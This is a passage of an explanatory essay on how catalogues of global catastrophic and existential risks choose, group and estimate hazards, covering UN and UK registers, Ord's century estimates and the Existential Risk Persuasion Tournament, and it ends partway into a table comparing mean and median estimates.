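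Later studies suggest that ordinary people also care about those who do not yet exist. Caviola and colleagues found that participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which is closer to the total view than critics of utilitarianism might expect. Cremer and Kemp say this support for adding people depends on context, and they want public deliberation as well as surveys. Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that participants in the United States and China considered preventing extinction very important, but not more important than every other social problem.

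These results support including extinction in a public catalogue. They give less support to Bostrom's view that extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most of humanity, since many people share that view only after someone has described the future that would be lost.

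## How hazards are chosen and grouped

Once compilers have agreed on what counts as a catastrophe, they still have to choose which causes to list. They usually start with older lists or the opinions of specialists, then narrow down the candidates. They also have to decide where one hazard ends and the next begins. Most report how many documents they read and how many experts they asked, but they are often vaguer about the rule they used to exclude most candidates.

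### From 302 hazards to ten

In the 2015 Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, governments agreed to reduce the risk from every kind of hazard. No standard list of hazards existed, so the United Nations disaster-reduction office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, which represents scientific academies and unions, made one. The list's first version had 302 entries, called hazard information profiles, each with a definition, a scientific description and references.

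According to the UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), the compilers took candidate hazards from existing glossaries. To be kept, a hazard had to be able to affect a community, have "measurable spatial and temporal components", and be something people could act against both before and after it struck. The compilers left out underlying drivers of risk such as climate change, chains in which one hazard sets off another, and complex human activities that they could not reduce to a few hazards.

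The third test excludes any danger that nobody can do anything about, however deadly. This suits emergency planners, who have no use for such entries, but a researcher deciding what to study might want to start with those dangers. None of the tests sets a minimum size, so the current list includes hoar frost and cyberbullying as well as nuclear agents.

Stauffer and colleagues wanted to know which of the 302 could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. They surveyed specialists in expert groups linked to UNDRR and used 254 of the responses. For each hazard, they compared how many specialists thought it could escalate with how many thought it could not. All 26 who judged international armed conflict thought it could, which gave it 100% agreement. Flash floods got 49%, with 38 specialists in favour and 39 against. Stauffer and colleagues dropped every hazard with fewer than five responses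 and kept the ten with the highest agreement:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and the nuclear winter they could cause
- radioactive substances
- breakdowns of infrastructure, such as communication networks
- failures of and attacks on the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet)
- international armed conflict
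- damage that wars do to the environment

Agreement among respondents is a poor substitute for probability or severity. A hazard that all five of its respondents thought could escalate would rank above one that 95 out of 100 thought could. This may be why the list includes both algal blooms and nuclear winter. The minimum of five responses also removed obscure hazards, regardless of what the few people who knew about them thought. In describing their method, Stauffer and colleagues do not say why they stopped at ten or how probable escalation had to be before a specialist should answer yes.

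Neither AI nor climate change was among the 302 profiles. Respondents pointed out both omissions, and Stauffer and colleagues added the two separately, as processes that can create or amplify other hazards, so neither had to pass the agreement test used to select the other ten. They suggest that the profiles left them out because each covers a whole collection of hazards or is still emerging, and they hoped the next revision would consider the gap.

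That revision, published in 2025, produced 281 hazards and involved 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations, according to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025). AI is still not listed as a hazard in its own right, and no title in UNDRR's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) mentions it. The list does include seven cyber hazards, such as malware and phishing, as well as space debris and tunnel failure. Climate change has no entry either, though sea level rise and permafrost loss do. The rule against drivers and complex human activities would explain both absences, so they don't show that the revisers thought AI harmless.

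For chemicals, the revisers paid particular attention to the scale and frequency of past events. They gave ammonium nitrate its own profile because it has caused so many large explosions, and decided against one for phosphine because accidents with it tend to be small. This is a sensible way to choose among familiar chemicals, but as a general rule it would put any hazard whose worst form has not happened yet at a disadvantage.

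The revisers also redrew boundaries between hazards. They merged four tsunami profiles, which had differed only in what set off the wave, because a tsunami does the same damage whatever its cause. They reorganised the Internet of Things profile and four other cyber profiles into new entries such as denial-of-service attacks. Two years earlier, the Internet of Things had been one of the ten hazards with the most agreement in a survey. Because it no longer had its own profile, repeating the survey with the new list could not produce the same ten.

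### From more than 100 risks to 28

The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2024) drew more than 100 risks from over 40 risk reports by governments, companies and civil society groups. Researchers at the University of Denver's Pardee Center for International Futures then defined each risk, read the literature on it, estimated its likelihood by 2050 and analysed its impact. After a first cut, more than 20 technical specialists, mostly nominated by senior UN officials and agencies, reviewed the remaining risks. Two committees of senior officials endorsed the final 28.

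The UN then surveyed 1,111 people from governments, business, civil society, universities and its own staff, who rated the 28 risks for likelihood and severity. The list was already closed, and the group that had chosen the risks was much smaller and more official.

To stay on the list, a risk needed a "non-negligible" probability and a "significant negative impact on both humanity and ecosystems". The annex on method does not quantify either phrase or name the 70 or more candidates that the compilers rejected or merged, so readers cannot infer the thresholds from the results. Taken literally, the impact test would exclude a debt crisis that did not significantly harm ecosystems. The list includes "Widespread debt crisis", so the compilers presumably applied the test loosely.

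Some entries contain value judgments of their own. "Mass movement of people" includes voluntary migration by people looking for work, many of whom are glad they moved. Listing it as a risk gives more weight to the disruption than to what the migrants gain. The climate entry is "inaction on climate change", which makes the hazard a failure by governments, companies and individuals. Another compiler might have listed the warming itself. UN committees were very likely to include "collapse of multilateral institutions". It may well belong on the list, but someone who thought those institutions did little good would not count their collapse as a disaster for humanity.

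### Six hazards named by Congress

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which orders the government to assess threats that could destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm human civilisation. The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), gives six examples: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. It doesn't mention AI by name.

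Because these are only examples, officials could add others. A solar storm that destroyed power grids would seem to meet the definition. But the Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult experts regularly on each of the six examples, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*. It therefore guarantees consultation with specialists in supervolcanoes but not with specialists in solar storms.

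The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the first assessment to a research centre run by RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) takes its six headings from the Act but narrows "emerging technologies" to AI and moves synthetic biology into the chapter on pandemics. The researchers used published, unclassified literature and searched it only for the six hazards already chosen, so they would not have found a seventh. The report uses severe solar storms to illustrate options for managing risk but gives them no chapter.

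Willis and colleagues also list geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, among the experimental ways to limit global warming, while the UN's 28 risks include "geoengineering disasters". A remedy can be dangerous, so the two classifications are compatible, but each list on its own would give readers a very different first impression of the technology.

### Counting mentions and collecting everything

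Another method is to count how often other authors mention each risk. Rumtin Sepasspour went through 31 books and seven reports in 2023, according to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, Florian Jehn's review of catastrophe lists. The most frequently mentioned risks were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. Willis and colleagues covered the same hazards except ecological collapse. Jehn thinks these eight should probably be considered the field's main list.

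The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small and its authors read one another. It also depends on which documents one counts. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN's digital library for existential threats and found that nuclear war accounted for 69% of the explicit mentions. AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes had received very little or no attention.

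In 2024, Giuseppe Dal Prá and colleagues instead looked for neglected dangers. They asked 32 scientists, including Jehn, for global issues that were "flying under the radar", received 96 suggestions and kept the 15 that a majority considered most important. These include governments' declining ability to provide services and the possibility that the oceans will absorb less carbon dioxide. Widely recognised dangers had little chance of being included, so the result is not a list of the worst risks.

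The broadest collection comes from Lassi Tähtinen and colleagues, who reviewed 1,714 documents and interviewed 54 experts for a 2024 study. They identified 153 possible crises: 34 political, 32 environmental, 31 technological, 25 social, cultural or health-related, 23 economic and eight legal. Uncontrolled AI is in the same category as lack of access to broadband, so the threshold for severity was evidently low. The collection is more useful for checking whether a shorter list omits something than for setting priorities.

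At the other extreme, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five risks, each in a chapter by an invited expert. The foreword calls them "today's most threatening" global catastrophic risks but doesn't explain the choice. The report has no chapter on pandemics, six years after COVID-19 began to spread, and its chapter on AI is about the use of AI in military decisions.

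The table compares how five of these lists treat the same dangers.

| Danger | UNDRR profiles, 2025 | United Nations, 28 risks | Willis and colleagues | Sepasspour's count | Global Challenges Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No entry | One entry, with other frontier technologies | One chapter | One entry | Military decisions only |
| Climate change | No entry, but some of its effects listed | Listed as inaction | One chapter, on rapid and severe change | One entry | One chapter |
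| Pandemics | Split by disease | "New pandemic", plus a wider entry for "biorisks" | One chapter, natural and engineered together | One entry, with biotechnology separate | No chapter |
| Supervolcanoes | Split by what the volcano emits | Inside "natural hazard risks" | One chapter | One entry | No chapter |
| Asteroids | Split into airburst, impact and near-Earth object | Grouped with solar flares | One chapter | One entry | One chapter |

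Catalogues often include the same danger but divide it differently. UNDRR's list has five volcanic entries, for ash, lava, mudflows, hot gas currents, and gases and aerosols. A mayor at the foot of a volcano needs those distinctions, because people can walk away from most lava but not from a hot gas current. Someone worried about worldwide famine needs an entry that covers all very large eruptions, which UNDRR's list doesn't have.

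### A representative register

British officials look for a range of risks "representative of the risk landscape" rather than a complete list, according to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), written for the 2023 edition of the register. They consult government departments, the devolved administrations, government scientists and outside experts. A department or agency then "owns" each risk and assesses it. A danger that falls between departments is probably less likely to be included, because no department is clearly responsible for assessing it.

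A sample of hazards is enough if planners prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital, for example, needs the same backup generator whether a storm, a cyberattack or a solar flare cuts off the power. A hazard's absence therefore doesn't mean that officials think it improbable or mild.

The methodology has no test of whether the selection is representative, because there is no complete list of possible disasters to compare it with. The argument from common consequences holds only for disasters no larger than the largest on the list. Plans for a blackout lasting days may be little help if harvests fail around the world for several years. This limit is especially important because national assessments tend to omit the largest risks.

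### Acute and chronic risks

The 2020 edition of the British register included some long-running problems, or chronic risks. Officials removed them from the internal assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. Governments usually deal with chronic risks through changes in policy, while acute risks may need an emergency response. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published separately in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks under seven themes.

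The line between the two depends on the kind of response a problem needs, not on how much harm it does. Antimicrobial resistance, in which germs evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them, is a chronic risk. The 2023 methodology puts its toll at 7,600 deaths a year in the UK. At that rate it would kill 38,000 people over five years, the period officials use to assess accidents and natural hazards, but it does not appear on the matrix with them. Stauffer and colleagues' respondents, who were asked about escalation, put it among their top ten.

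Listing acute risks separately helps emergency planners, who cannot rehearse for the slow decline of antibiotics as they can for a flood. But ministers and journalists may treat the better-known list as the list of what matters. *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025), a minister's written answer, may encourage this by describing the register's acute risks as events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". Most are unlikely to occur in that time. The top likelihood band on the 2023 scale starts at a 25% chance, because all the risks on the scale have a relatively low likelihood.

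Chronic risks can also make acute ones worse. A pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the bacterial infections that follow a virus. According to Jarvis's answer, officials consider such trends when they review the register.

AI is hard to classify as either chronic or acute, as the 2023 methodology acknowledges. A gradual loss of trust in what people read online is chronic, but a cyberattack carried out by AI agents over a weekend would be acute, because it would be a discrete event that needed an emergency response. The government lists AI among the chronic risks, so planning for sudden AI events depends on scenarios written with other causes in mind. Those scenarios may be enough for an ordinary power cut, but they seem less adequate for an attack that keeps adapting while engineers try to restore the supply.

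### Grouping by outcome, system, defence and vulnerability

Scholars have more freedom than officials to rearrange their lists, and they have tried several principles. Bostrom sorts catastrophes by outcome into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A nuclear war is a bang if it kills everyone and a crunch if the survivors never rebuild, so one cause can belong to two classes. Unrelated causes can also share a class, as bangs include both an asteroid impact and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might unknowingly be living. Sorting by outcome is useful for thinking about what humanity could lose, but it offers little help in preventing the loss.

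In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed sorting scenarios by how they unfold, as Existential Crunch describes. They first ask which critical system fails, from physical and biogeochemical systems to the bodies of living things and human technology. They then ask how the harm spreads around the world. It may be global by nature, travel through networks people have built, or copy itself as a virus does. Finally, they ask whether prevention fails among individuals, in the dealings between them, in institutions or at some level beyond institutions. When they applied these questions to eight scenarios, from asteroids to weaponised AI, they found that many threaten the food system, a weakness that is easy to miss in a list sorted by cause.

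Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort by the layer of defence that could stop a catastrophe. Prevention keeps it from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global disaster from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is a product:

*P*(extinction) = *P*(start) × *P*(global, if started) × *P*(extinction, if global)

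If a type of disaster has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of then becoming global and a 5% chance of then killing everyone, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three numbers reduces it to 0.05%, so a neglected stage may offer the easiest improvement. Someone who cares mainly about deaths short of extinction would weigh the stages differently, because better resilience at the last stage might save the species without preventing the global disaster.

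Other authors start from vulnerability. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, 2018) argues that a focus on dramatic hazards hides the weaknesses in societies and technology that would turn a survivable shock into a catastrophe. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the danger comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that the global system produces. Trade, for example, makes food cheaper but leaves importing countries dependent on a few exporters.

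Vulnerabilities are harder to list than hazards. Dependence on imported grain, for example, has no date or place and does no harm until something else goes wrong, so it is difficult to give it a probability. This may be why the UNDRR and International Science Council have hundreds of standard hazard profiles but report that nobody has done comparable work on exposure or vulnerability. Their 2025 revision adds diagrams of which hazards can trigger others, such as a tropical storm that floods the sewers and leads to a cholera outbreak. The diagrams leave out hazards that coincide without one triggering the other, as well as vulnerabilities such as the condition of the sewers.

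### An asteroid under two schemes

Willis and colleagues estimate that an object about three kilometres across hits Earth roughly once every ten million years and causes devastation worldwide. Many of the deaths would probably come gradually, as dust and soot blocked sunlight and crops failed far from the crater.

Under the defence-in-depth scheme, prevention is the obvious place to start with asteroids, because people can hope to stop them, unlike most natural hazards. Astronomers can find a large asteroid and calculate its path years ahead, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. The remedy would therefore be a telescope survey with a deflection mission held ready. If it worked, it would prevent any deaths from an impact, but it would not reduce any other danger.

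Avin and colleagues' first question is which system fails, and for an impact the answer is the food supply. The natural remedy is food that needs little sunlight, such as stored grain, seaweed or food that factories make from gas or wood. These measures would not save anyone near the impact, but they would also help after a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war, which could darken the sky in much the same way.

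The choice matters more for volcanoes than for asteroids. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to make a supereruption less likely, and they estimate that one occurs about every 15,000 years, several hundred times as often as the impact of a three-kilometre asteroid. A supereruption may well be less deadly, but food reserves would be needed for one far more often.

Both schemes allow for both remedies, since resilience is one of the three layers and Avin and colleagues also ask why prevention failed. But a funder who could afford only one project might well choose the telescope after reading one classification and the food research after reading the other, even with no disagreement about asteroids.

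### How splitting a risk lowers its rank

Grouping can also change a risk's position in a ranking. On the British scale, each likelihood band covers chances five times as high as the band below. The top three bands are 25% and above, 5% to 25%, and 1% to 5%.

Suppose officials give a severe pandemic a 6% chance in the next five years, which puts it in the 5–25% band. If they split it into three scenarios, for influenza, a coronavirus and some other germ, each with a 2% chance and the same impact, and assume at most one will happen, all three fall in the 1–5% band. The total chance of a pandemic is still 6%, but a reader looking for the most likely disasters will find pandemics one band lower.

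The UK Government splits a risk when the scenarios would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning. Coastal, river and surface water floods therefore have separate entries. This rule is reasonable for planners, since a sea wall does not prevent flooding from blocked drains. But a finance minister might want to know the chance of a serious flood of any kind, which three separate dots on the matrix do not directly show.

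Grouping risks and averaging their scores can also hide likelihood. For security reasons, the 2023 register groups some sensitive risks and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. If a group contained three independent risks, each with a 20% chance, its average would fall in the 5–25% band. But the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which is well inside the top band.

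Splitting a hazard into two survey entries can increase its total points or divide them between the entries. The United Nations asked respondents to name five risks for priority action and gave five points to the first choice, four to the second and so on. Its list has both "new pandemic" and "biorisks", a category that includes outbreaks of disease. Someone who worries mainly about disease can rank them first and second, giving the subject nine points. But if half of such people choose only one entry and half choose only the other, each entry gets half the points that a single entry would have received.

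Kaplan and Garrick's curve avoids the problem because it adds the scenarios' probabilities together. Three mutually exclusive 2% pandemics with the same death toll contribute 6% to it, as the single entry did. The makers of a register could also avoid it by printing a total probability beside each family of scenarios, but they would first have to work out how the scenarios are related. Three independent 2% risks have a 5.9% chance of producing at least one disaster, while three that always happen together have a 2% chance.

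## How likelihood is judged without a record of past events

Researchers cannot estimate the probability of human extinction from past cases, as flood planners can with decades of river levels. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI, which many catalogues rank near the top, have never caused a global disaster of any size, but researchers still assign them probabilities. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 such estimates, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and rated the methods behind them. They found that no method was best and that the most rigorous ones tended to be the hardest to use. Among the sources, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI.

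### Extrapolation and causal chains

Wars, epidemics and solar flares come in many sizes, and the small ones are common enough to count. An analyst can take the record of small events, assume a rule for how quickly frequency falls as size grows, and calculate the chance of an event far larger than any so far. One common rule is a power law. Among events that kill at least *m* people, the share that kill at least *x* is

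*P*(deaths ≥ *x*) = (*m*/*x*)ᵅ

where *α* sets how fast large events become rare. Suppose the record consists of attacks that killed at least a thousand people, and the question is how many will kill a billion. If *α* is 1, the answer is one in a million. If it is 0.5, the answer is one in a thousand. A short record may fit both values tolerably well, so the result can depend on a choice that the data barely constrain.

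The past may also be a poor guide to the present. Laboratories are safer than they were, but more people fly and live in megacities, which could help a disease spread. Beard and colleagues add that history has an "anthropic shadow": a catastrophe that killed all our ancestors would have left nobody to record it, so any surviving species will find no such catastrophe in its past, however likely one was. Near misses can correct for some of this bias. Astronomers who had seen several large asteroids pass close to Earth would not conclude from a century without a strike that the risk was low.

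Another approach is to break the unprecedented disaster into steps that have precedents, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. Martin Hellman did this for a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, using a sequence of four events. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk has the same form. The usual problem is that errors multiply too. If an analyst overestimates each of four probabilities by a factor of three, the product is 81 times too high. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster, so the product understates the total risk.

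The widest disagreement in the review is over research that makes influenza viruses more transmissible. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that this research would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such research, used the same model, but his answer differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million. Both sides showed their working, so readers can at least see which inputs they disagree about.

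Engineers reduce these problems with fault trees, which allow for several routes to a failure, and with Bayesian networks, which also allow for steps that tend to fail together. Both methods need someone who knows the system well. In 2020, Beard and colleagues did not know of anyone who had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

### Individual judgment and structured elicitation

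The quickest method is for one person to read the evidence, think about it and estimate the probability. Beard and colleagues rate this method very low for handling uncertainty. People tend to be overconfident and to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and both habits do more harm once an estimate is publicly attributed to someone. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few people who publish estimates mention having had any.

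Where evidence is sparse, an estimate can depend largely on its starting assumption. Some philosophers base theirs on the doomsday argument, which holds that we are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live, so the future may be shorter than we hope. One version puts the chance that humanity will die out within the next century at 20%, while another puts the chance that it will die out within 5,100 years at less than 2.5%.

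Averaging many people's guesses can cancel out their errors if the errors are independent, but specialists who attend the same conferences probably share quite a few errors. Structured expert elicitation is meant to improve the guesses before they are averaged. In the Delphi technique, panel members answer separately, and a facilitator gives everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Members with extreme answers have to justify them, and then everyone revises their answers.

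Careful questioning can change what experts judge possible, as David Manheim found when he interviewed infectious-disease experts. Many rejected the idea that a natural disease could kill a billion people. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health services would always stop it in time.

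Two common problems with expert elicitation are that the choice of panel may in effect determine the answer, and that members may move towards agreement to avoid conflict. Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, but nobody can test an expert's record on extinctions. Beard and colleagues still wanted the field to use elicitation much more, especially for AI.

### Ord's estimates for the century

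Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice*, which covers the next hundred years, is a careful example of individual judgment.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
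| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All hazards together** | **1 in 6** |

For asteroids and volcanoes, Ord could begin with scientific estimates of how often impacts and eruptions occur. For AI, he began with what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI has about a 1 in 2 chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He then asked how likely such systems were to take control of the future. His final estimate of 1 in 10 implies a chance of about 1 in 5 for that second step.

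Ord acknowledges that many people would start with a tiny probability and raise it only in response to hard evidence, but he prefers to start with an overall impression and adjust it. He concedes that the starting point matters when evidence is thin, and warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high, the correct figure would be about the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. His estimates allow for the chance that humanity will start to take these risks seriously, whereas Beard and colleagues read most estimates as assuming business as usual.

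People cite Ord's table widely, which worries some researchers. In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), the economist Ezra Karger points out that it holds the forecasts of one person, who may not know each field as well as its specialists do. He also recalls an online debate in which an expert cited Ord's figures and a skilled forecaster dismissed them as "one random philosopher's beliefs". Beard and colleagues had complained that some earlier authors presented a lot of evidence and then a number, with no method connecting the two. This criticism seems fair for much of Ord's table, but less so for the AI figure, which he derives in at least two steps that a reader can dispute.

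### One in six for volcanoes

In 2022 Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani wrote in *Nature* that the chance of a magnitude 7 volcanic eruption this century is about one in six. This is the same as Ord's figure for all existential risks combined. It is more than 1,600 times his figure for volcanoes, which covers only eruptions that permanently destroy humanity's potential.

The magnitude 7 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815 killed tens of thousands of people and ruined harvests as far away as Europe, but it did not threaten civilisation. A supereruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it ejects at least ten times as much material as a magnitude 7 eruption. Willis and colleagues' estimate of one supereruption every 15,000 years implies a chance of about 1 in 150 per century. For Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 to be right as well, about one supereruption in 67 would have to cause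 an existential catastrophe.

The three estimates are compatible. Cassidy and Mani's figure is a good reason for governments to prepare for failed harvests and disrupted trade, but it provides very little information about extinction. Geologists can improve the first two figures by studying ice cores and old deposits. The one in 67 estimate depends on how well societies would cope with years of poor harvests, so geologists cannot settle it by counting eruptions.

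### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a forecasting tournament, many people predict the same events and the organisers score the predictions afterwards. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. Later that year, Karger and Philip Tetlock helped run a tournament designed for existential risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

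The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections up to about two years ahead. The organisers recruited experts from universities, laboratories and think tanks, and through their own contacts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts were therefore far from a random sample of their professions.

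Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction and a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions.

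The organisers set money aside to reward accurate forecasts of events up to 2030, and paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Rewarding accuracy about 2100 was more difficult, since few people will think harder now for a small payment due then. So the organisers asked participants for their own estimates, unpaid, and also paid them for closely predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, a method they call reciprocal scoring. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid for matching superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-term questions as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no such reward.

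### What the participants estimated

The table gives median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. For AI, nuclear war and pathogens, the experts are specialists in that hazard. The last row covers all the experts.

| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
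| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

Experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk from asteroids and other natural causes, for which scientists have useful records. But the experts' estimates were about eight times as high for AI and a hundred times as high for engineered pathogens. The pathogen figure is weak because only seven biology specialists answered the final survey. The organisers also kept the questions on catastrophic and extinction-level disease out of the team discussions because written arguments might give someone dangerous ideas.

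The organisers also asked about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median estimate for the probability of any such catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 9%. For catastrophes caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The hazard that superforecasters ranked first depended on the definition of disaster. They considered nuclear war, at 4%, nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe of this size, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

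Ord's figures are hard to compare directly with the superforecasters' because existential catastrophe is broader than extinction and his period is about twenty years longer. But he considers engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe, while superforecasters thought nuclear war seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The difference in definition probably does not fully explain why they rank the two risks in opposite order.

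Participants did have a historical record for one milder outcome, a natural disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Teams most often put its past rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 21% to 24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts were lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biology specialists. Most participants adjusted the historical rate downward, usually because of modern medicine, and they disagreed mainly about how much of the historical record still applies.

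### Why few people changed their minds

Participants spent four months on the questions and could earn money by persuading one another, but they barely converged. The partial exception was AI, where the specialists' median probability of extinction fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger puts little weight on the change because news during those months may have caused it. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

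*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says the participants' stubbornness would be puzzling if they had been weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views and faced little risk of embarrassment because the events were so far away. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were. This fits the idea that they were seeking confirmation, but people who honestly expect slow change followed by disaster would also make moderate short-term forecasts.

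The discussion format may have been partly to blame. Some participants complained of slow replies and of knowing little more about their teammates than an anonymous username. Critics also objected that participants had too many subjects to cover, so the institute brought together 22 people to examine AI alone in more depth. One side put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours each, they mostly understood one another's arguments but still disagreed. They expected the answer to even the most informative short-term question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point by 2030.

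The two sides disagreed much less about the very long term. The worried side gave a 40% chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. They had stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters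 assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts assigned them 24.6%.

Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although forecasts based on the group's median were considerably more accurate than individual ones.

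The institute found no significant link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term estimates, so it could not use accuracy to show whose long-term estimates to trust, as it had hoped. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress does not show this either. In a survey after the tournament, described on the EA Forum, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who now expect faster progress should probably raise their estimates, but their survey answers suggest that these would still be lower than the specialists'.

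### Whom to ask, and how

Choosing participants is partly a choice about whose fears count. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the dangers. A compiler who excludes AI safety researchers loses the people who have thought about the problem longest, but consulting only them means relying on people who chose that career partly because they were worried.

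The way a compiler weights answers can affect an estimate as much as the choice of people to ask. Counting only the fifth of AI specialists who best predicted other participants' views would lower the specialists' median estimate for the probability of AI extinction from 3% to 0.24%, though that group had only five members. Scoring people on such predictions, known as reciprocal scoring, may also favour those who know one another's opinions well, as many superforecasters do.

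The way a question is asked can change the answer more than any of this. Several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of AI extinction by 2100, which was between the estimates of the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament. Researchers then showed them the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained, perhaps because they meant only "very unlikely". Nobody had tried this on experts or superforecasters when Karger described it in 2024, so it is unclear how much their estimates would change.

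### Mean or median

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that each of two hazards will cause extinction this century.

| Hazard | The five answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
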